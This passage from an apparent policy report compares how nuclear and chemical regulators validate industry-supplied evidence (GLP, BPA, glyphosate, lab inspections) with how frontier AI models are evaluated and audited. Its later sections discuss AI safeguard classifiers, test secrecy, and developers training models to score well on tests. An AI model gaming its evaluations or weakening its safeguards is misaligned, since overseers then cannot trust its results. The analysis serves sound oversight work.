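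The developer must then state the test's limits. The allergy test is unsuitable for metals, which react with proteins differently, and it can miss chemicals that become allergenic only after enzymes in the skin alter them. A negative result alone is therefore not enough to clear a chemical. Finally, independent experts review the study. The OECD publishes many of the validation and peer-review reports and lists them in *Validation reports for methods developed as Test Guidelines*, so outsiders can examine the evidence behind a test as well as the instructions for running it.

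### Why half the alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms when few chemicals are harmful. Suppose a regulator uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful. The test correctly flags 90 of the harmful chemicals and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its 180 positive results are false.

The negative results are much more reliable than the positive ones. Of the 820 chemicals the test clears, only 10 (about 1.2%) are harmful. A validation study can make positive results look more reliable than they will be in use, because organisers deliberately include many harmful chemicals. If half the chemicals in the study were harmful, 90% of the positive results would be correct.

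A second test can reduce the share of false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If the regulator runs it on the 180 positives, it will flag 81 of the harmful chemicals and only 9 of the harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms will be correct. But the two tests together will miss 19 of the 100 harmful chemicals instead of 10. If the tests tend to miss the same harmful chemicals or raise the same false alarms, the second adds less information.

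Regulators increasingly use defined approaches, which are fixed combinations of tests with a rule for turning the results into one conclusion. Guidance Document 34 predates most of these approaches. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods and defined approaches* describes a revision, due in 2027, that will cover them and give clearer criteria for when a test is ready for validation.

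Guidance Document 34 acknowledges that regulators accept many older animal tests without formal validation by current criteria, because of their long record of use. A new test may therefore face a stricter examination than the animal test it would replace. A long record is some evidence that a test is practical and repeatable, but weaker evidence that it predicts a chemical's effects in people, since regulators seldom learn what those effects are.

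Paying for validation is also difficult. Academic researchers have little to gain from repeating the same experiment in several laboratories, because journals rarely publish the results. Small companies need investors to cover the cost. In 2023, the OECD called for public funding of validation. Until governments provide it, a useful test may stay out of the guidelines because nobody has paid to validate it.

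### Who pays, tests, audits and decides

American pesticide law and the EU's REACH regulation of 2006 both require companies to supply the evidence on their chemicals. The American law requires the EPA's approval before a pesticide goes on sale. REACH covers industrial chemicals more broadly, and usually requires a company to register a chemical if it makes or imports at least a tonne of it a year.

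| | US pesticide law | EU REACH regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for tests | Company seeking approval | Companies registering the chemical, which share data and costs |
| Runs tests | Company or a laboratory it hires | Company or a laboratory it hires |
| Inspects laboratories | EPA's enforcement office | National GLP inspectors |
| Reviews the data | EPA's pesticide office | European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and national authorities |
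| Decides | EPA approves or refuses each product | Registration is not a safety approval; the European Commission can restrict dangerous uses |

Under either law, the company that pays for the first study helps its competitors, which makes sharing the cost a problem. According to EPA (1984), a 1979 American rule required applicants who cited another company's data to offer compensation. This protected the first company's investment, but newcomers sometimes had to offer payment for a large and poorly defined collection of studies.

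The American system depends on laboratory inspections that seldom happen. GAO found that from 2009 to 2013, the EPA inspected 51 to 80 of about 1,400 eligible laboratories a year. At that rate, the average laboratory would wait 18 to 27 years for an inspection, whereas the FDA aimed to inspect its laboratories about every two years. The EPA had cut its inspectors from eight to four. It was also no longer in contact with the FDA's inspectors, and in 38 cases the two agencies inspected the same laboratory in the same year.

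Most inspections took place after the EPA had approved the pesticide. Officials told GAO that in the previous five years they had not refused or revoked any approval because of an inspection, though they had sometimes required a company to repeat a study. That record could mean that most laboratories were honest, or that four inspectors were too few to catch the dishonest ones. The EPA's scientists reviewed every submitted study, but a report can look sound until somebody compares it with the raw data, as had happened with IBT.

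Under REACH, the more common problem is missing evidence. ECHA completed 286 compliance checks in 2018 and found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of them. It chooses many of the dossiers it checks because it suspects a problem, so the share among all dossiers is probably lower. A gap also doesn't show that the chemical is dangerous. Some companies had argued from data on similar chemicals instead of running a new test, and ECHA found the comparison unconvincing.

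The EU originally required the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check at least 5% of dossiers and raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. If a dossier is incomplete, the chemical usually stays on the market while its makers supply the missing information. In the United States, a company whose pesticide application lacks a required study generally can't start selling the product until it has resolved the gap, although the EPA can grant conditional approval in some cases.

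### Advisers who judge the evidence

Agencies often ask outside scientists to help them interpret company studies. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff examined committees that advised the EPA and the FDA. She was sceptical of two popular remedies for bad decisions, which were to hand technical questions to independent scientists and to open them to wider public participation and challenge. In the cases she studied, regulatory science seldom provided a clear answer that scientists could simply report, and adversarial hearings tended to undermine the available evidence without producing anything an agency could use.

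In 1985, the EPA proposed to ban Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree until they ripened, after animal studies linked it and one of its breakdown products to cancer. The law required the agency to consult its pesticide advisory panel, which found the studies too weak to support a ban. The EPA dropped the proposal and told the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new tests. Early results in 1989 again indicated tumours, and Uniroyal withdrew Alar from food crops that year amid public alarm.

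The panel may have been right about the studies, even though the EPA's suspicion later gained support. Jasanoff criticized the panel's role. It ruled on a nearly finished decision, so any scientific doubt became a public defeat for the agency. The EPA's clean-air advisers, who helped with the ozone standard, instead worked with officials through successive drafts, which gave both sides time to agree on what the evidence could support. Jasanoff thought this worked better, provided the scientists stayed independent enough to be credible.

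She also found that advisers' approval protected agencies politically, since opponents found it harder to attack a decision that respected scientists had endorsed. This protection is useful when the advice is good, but an agency may also want approval for a decision it has already made. She studied selected cases, so her book is better evidence of how such relationships succeed or fail than of how often they do.

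### Good records of the wrong experiment

The main objection to GLP is that it certifies a study's records, not its relevance. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of chemical regulation, made this argument to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and added that a client still pays the laboratory. A laboratory can follow its plan exactly and archive every observation while testing the chemical on an animal that is insensitive to it.

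Critics made that charge in the dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics and can linings that imitates the hormone oestrogen. The FDA's 2008 draft assessment relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies, which followed GLP and found no harm at low doses. Many smaller university studies had reported effects at such doses, but the FDA gave them little weight, and its outside advisers criticised it for leaving so many of them out.

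The following year, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that GLP was a poor criterion for choosing data. One of the two studies had used a strain of rat that they considered insensitive to oestrogen. If they were right, finding no effect in those rats was weak evidence that BPA had none. Rochelle Tyl, who had led both studies, replied that her studies used large groups of animals, tested several doses and gave the chemical by mouth, as in human exposure. Many university studies had used few animals or a single dose, or had injected the chemical. Her mouse study had also included animals given oestrogen, and their response was good evidence that the mice in that study were not insensitive to it.

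American agencies then organised a joint experiment called CLARITY-BPA. FDA scientists ran a two-year rat study under GLP, and university researchers used their own methods to examine animals from the same programme. The FDA reported in 2018 that the main study found few effects. Critics pointed to an increase in mammary tumours in one group at the lowest dose. The FDA suspected chance, because there was no similar increase at higher doses. The critics replied that hormones can have effects at low doses that disappear at higher ones. Better records could not settle this, because the two sides disagreed about what pattern would count as evidence of harm.

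EFSA considered both kinds of study in 2023 and cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. It based the new limit mainly on changes in immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute doubted that those changes showed harm to people and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. The agencies had more evidence because they admitted academic studies, but they still had to decide which effects mattered.

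### The split over glyphosate

Agencies disagreed even more publicly about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be carcinogenic, and the EPA later reached a similar view. IBT had done some of the original Roundup safety studies. Monsanto acknowledged in *Testing fraud* (2005) that an audit had found some of them invalid, and said it had repeated them all, so the later dispute did not depend on IBT's data.

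IARC and the regulators disagreed about glyphosate partly because IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it will do so at realistic doses. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA also doubted that glyphosate could cause cancer. The agencies also used different evidence. IARC considered published research, including studies of the commercial products, which contain other ingredients. EFSA and the EPA concentrated more on glyphosate itself and relied heavily on unpublished company studies.

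In a 2019 paper, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage that the EPA and IARC had used. He reported that 99% of the company studies behind the EPA's assessment were negative, whereas 70% of the published studies that IARC considered were positive. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but others can check his count.

The gap does not show which group of studies was right, because companies have reason to prefer tests that find no harm, while journals have reason to prefer papers that report an effect. The two groups also tested different substances in different ways. Defenders of the regulators argue that company studies, unlike many academic papers, follow standard methods and come with raw data that officials can inspect. These practices help officials detect invented or selectively reported results, but they cannot establish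 that the standard methods test for the right kinds of damage.

The EPA's advisers disagreed about glyphosate when they met in December 2016, and some thought the agency had not followed its guidelines for assessing cancer risk. In 2022, a federal appeals court agreed with that criticism and overturned the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. The court found that the EPA had not justified its conclusion under its own rules, but it did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023.

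European courts ruled that the public should have access to unpublished company studies on glyphosate. Since March 2021, companies seeking EU approval of a pesticide have had to notify EFSA of each study they commission before it begins. Officials can compare these notifications with the application and ask about any missing studies.

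## What comparisons with nuclear and chemical regulation show for AI

Nuclear and chemical regulators took decades to work out when to trust a company's evidence. AI agencies could save time by borrowing their methods, if the problems are similar enough. Few of the many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology cover how regulators check tests.

### The studies that make the comparison

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. They started from critical infrastructure, favoured sectors with many patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight are American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software and company accounts, and the ninth covers online platforms in the EU. Nuclear power appears only through the cybersecurity of its plants, and chemical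 testing doesn't appear.

The researchers divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They also rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, such as potential harm to outsiders and the cost of verifying a company's claims. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where harm, uncertainty, verification costs and secrecy were high. The researchers therefore wanted public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests. Private auditors under public oversight would handle simple benchmarks and most reviews of governance and security.

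That advice depends on where AI belongs among the nine regimes, which the ratings leave unclear. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and accounting 1.43, while AI received a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which includes six of the nine. Some of the measures are also crude, such as counting pages of international standards to help judge uncertainty about risk. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors. Stein and colleagues also acknowledged that they neither measured whether the regimes work nor established causes, so their study is better evidence of where governments currently do the auditing than of where they should.

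*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works found through academic databases, web searches and reference lists. Most concern the early nuclear age, rivalry between great powers or international institutions. The works on domestic safety regulation, which are the closest to model testing, are few and recent, and Hatz calls them "quite optimistic". The selection may partly explain the optimism, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably excluded any that simply dismissed the comparison.

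Kalkar and colleagues (2026) came closest to applying the nuclear precedent to model testing. They cited the NRC's guidance on validating accident models and the FDA's guidance on laboratory methods for drugs as examples of regulators reviewing whether a method is valid. They proposed that AI evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for a question. But they cited the precedents only briefly and did not examine how well the precedents fit AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from six fields, including food safety, aviation and finance, and warned that these lessons do not solve AI's distinctive problems. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) used aviation, medicines and finance as comparisons.

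Writers also tend to choose famous cases. The failed cooling tests in Idaho and the fraud at IBT produced hearings, court records and books, whereas a sound approval leaves little to study. Scandals show how a system can fail, but not how often it does or whether later reforms prevented another failure. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about the "n=1 problem". The nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone under different rules.

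### Who does what in the three fields

The table compares American practice, with pesticides standing for chemicals.

| Function | Nuclear reactors | Pesticides | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | NRC | EPA, drawing on OECD guidelines | Mostly the developer; federal agencies for the classified cyber benchmark |
| Pays | Applicant for its calculations; government for much of the research | Applicant | Developer, government or donors, depending on who tests |
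| Tests | Applicant calculates; government and industry laboratories run experiments | Applicant or a laboratory it hires | Developer, invited evaluators and federal agencies |
| Checks | NRC staff, who can run their own programs | EPA reviewers and laboratory inspectors | Evaluators and agencies, within the access the developer allows |
| Advises in public | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | EPA's scientific advisory panel | No standing committee on releases |
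| Decides | NRC | EPA | Developer, unless the Commerce Department restricts exports |

Companies pay for and produce much of the evidence in nuclear, chemical and AI regulation, so AI developers are not unusual in testing their own products. AI differs from the other two fields because no outside body publishes the standard, has a right to the records or must give reasons for a decision.

Even a mature regime can lose these protections. Brundage and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration delegated more and more of its work until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, and in internal surveys 39% reported "undue pressure" from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency that relied on a developer's staff to certify its models would face the same danger.

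### The missing theory of harm

The engineers disagreed about how steam and water would behave during emergency cooling of a broken reactor, but they agreed on the underlying physics. That helped them apply results from LOFT, the small test reactor, to full-sized ones, because they could work out which effects should matter more at full size and design experiments to check.

Chemical tests rely on biology that people and laboratory animals largely share. Toxicologists call the steps from a chemical's first effect to an illness an adverse outcome pathway. *AOP-Wiki EMOD 3.0* (2026) defines these pathways as models that causally link mechanisms measurable in a laboratory to adverse outcomes. The protein-binding test for skin allergies measures an early step in one such pathway, before immune cells respond and later contact causes a rash.

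No accepted theory connects an AI model's score to harm in this way. Finding software flaws helps an attacker, but nobody can calculate how many more attacks would succeed if a model found 34 of 50 flaws instead of 30. An evaluator who wants to extend the result to a bank's software has to rely on experience and judgement.

The nuclear industry's statistical methods are easier to apply to AI than its physics. If an evaluator draws 59 simulated attacks at random and the model fails at all of them, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model would succeed in fewer than 5% of such attacks. The same arithmetic applies to 59 runs of a reactor simulation, and in both cases the result covers only what the simulation includes.

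However, the older regulators acted without a complete theory. The AEC prescribed pessimistic assumptions while it still understood some of the physics poorly. An AI agency could do likewise by testing models without safeguards, with good tools and many attempts. This would make developers' results easier to compare, but the agency still wouldn't know where to set the threshold. The AEC could base its 2,200 °F limit on experiments that damaged real cladding, and AI has no equivalent experiment.

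Models also differ from reactors and chemicals because developers can train them to do well on a test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. In the simulation, keeping the test questions private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast, but the result suggests that secrecy, the usual remedy for leaked questions, can have side effects that chemists using coded samples don't need to worry about.

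### Models that change after the test

A pesticide's active ingredient remains the same molecule, and a reactor's design changes slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

Safeguards can change even faster than models. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier within three weeks of the Commerce Department's order, and a company could weaken a classifier just as quickly. A regulator that relies on safeguards when approving a model therefore has to specify their version and settings and require the developer to report changes.

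The NRC's rule on errors in accident models could usefully be adapted to AI. A developer could repeat a fixed test after every update, adding up the sizes of the score changes, whether up or down, until the total was large enough to trigger a new review. The fifty-program test would be too small for this, because chance alone could shift the score by several points.

The timing of approval is harder to copy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules modelled on the aviation, drug and nuclear regulators would require developers to justify a model's safety before development starts. Reactor designers can calculate much of a plant's behaviour before building it. But people often learn what an AI model can do only after training, or even after release, as Belfield pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposed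 a risk assessment before a large training run and a separate release decision based on independent tests. This suits AI better because the early review can examine security and testing plans before the model's abilities are known.

### Where AI is easier to test

AI evaluators can test the actual product, while reactor regulators cannot melt a full-sized core to check a calculation. Repeating a software benchmark may also take only a few hours, while repeating a cancer study would take years. An evaluator who uses the same model, settings and tools can reproduce the test conditions almost exactly, although answers may still vary between runs. Uplift trials are harder to repeat because they depend on people.

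AI evaluations are inexpensive to repeat, which partly makes up for the missing theory. An agency can vary the instructions, tools and number of attempts and see how much the score changes, instead of arguing about each choice. But repeating the tests can't show whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can also withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June, whereas nobody can withdraw a pesticide already in the soil. An agency might therefore accept weaker evidence for a limited release of a hosted model, as long as someone monitors the release and has authority to stop it. Withdrawal can't undo an attack that has already happened, and it doesn't work once people have downloaded the weights.

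### Practices that AI agencies could adopt now

Inspecting records is the practice that needs the least adaptation for AI, because computers can log every run automatically. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, found little consistency in the details that developers publish. A standard report would help, but the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was discovered only when an inspector compared a report with the raw data. Inspectors of AI evaluations would need the right to see the complete logs, including those of abandoned runs.

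Regulators can also easily check whether laboratories get the same results. Three teams could run the fifty-program test independently from the same written instructions. If they got scores of 34, 33 and 21, the agency would know that something in the set-up needed fixing before anyone debated the threshold. CAISI and AISI already have the staff and software to try this.

Setting up a public advisory committee requires a law or an order but no new scientific research. Members with security clearances could read classified results and publish an opinion that left out the test questions. The proposal to have federally funded research centres assess models would add expertise but would not provide public advice.

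Agencies could also approve a testing method once and reuse it for later models. The NRC proposed going further in April 2026. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), companies could rely on safety findings that the Energy or War Department made for demonstration reactors, and the NRC would focus on new risks from commercial use. The Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so this would bring back some of the AEC's old conflict of interest. An AI agency could reduce that risk by reusing testing methods but still testing each new model.

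Accepting each other's test results would save regulators the most work. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries accept one another's chemical safety data, which saves about €309 million a year, according to the OECD. Britain and the United States could agree to accept each other's model tests in the same way and still make their own release decisions. But the chemical system depends on published test guidelines and on inspections that other countries can evaluate. The American cyber benchmark is classified, so an agreement would probably have to start with other tests.

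### Practices that need something AI lacks

Validating a test against known cases is much harder for AI than for chemicals. Chemists checked the protein-binding test for skin allergies against 157 chemicals with known results in mice. AI evaluators have far fewer models to test against, and no agreed way to label one dangerous. Even if they agreed on ten dangerous models and a test flagged all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 69%. The uncertainty would be even greater because models from the same company often share training data and methods.

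Independent checking on the NRC's scale also needs a large permanent staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. They based this partly on other regulators' staff numbers, scaled to the size of the AI industry. For example, they scaled about 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff up to between 1,250 and 2,000 for AI. The estimate is therefore very rough, but a small testing centre could not review every major model in depth.

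### The case against the comparison

Hatz summarises critics' main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, and that regulators can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

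Many of these objections are aimed at proposals for treaties and an international inspectorate. Hidden software is a serious problem for an arms inspector, but much less of one for an agency that receives the model from its developer. Belfield finds the analogy appealing because training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. These features could help a government find out who is training a model, but they would not make the test of the finished model more valid.

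A better objection to copying a reactor licence is that AI has so many uses. The NRC can concentrate on accidents that release radioactive material. Kalkar and colleagues note that one AI model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. Their rule that each finding covers only a stated use is convincing for hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but less convincing for hacking, because an attacker can use the same ability against almost any target. The nuclear and chemical precedents are therefore most useful for a few severe harms that an agency can specify in advance.

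Other critics see nuclear licensing as a warning about delay. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reported in July that the federal government had directed the NRC to overhaul its licensing rules to make its work faster, more efficient and more consistent. Anyone who recommends the nuclear model for AI has to say which parts to copy. An agency could require developers to compare predictions with experiments and report every error without adopting a licensing process that takes years.
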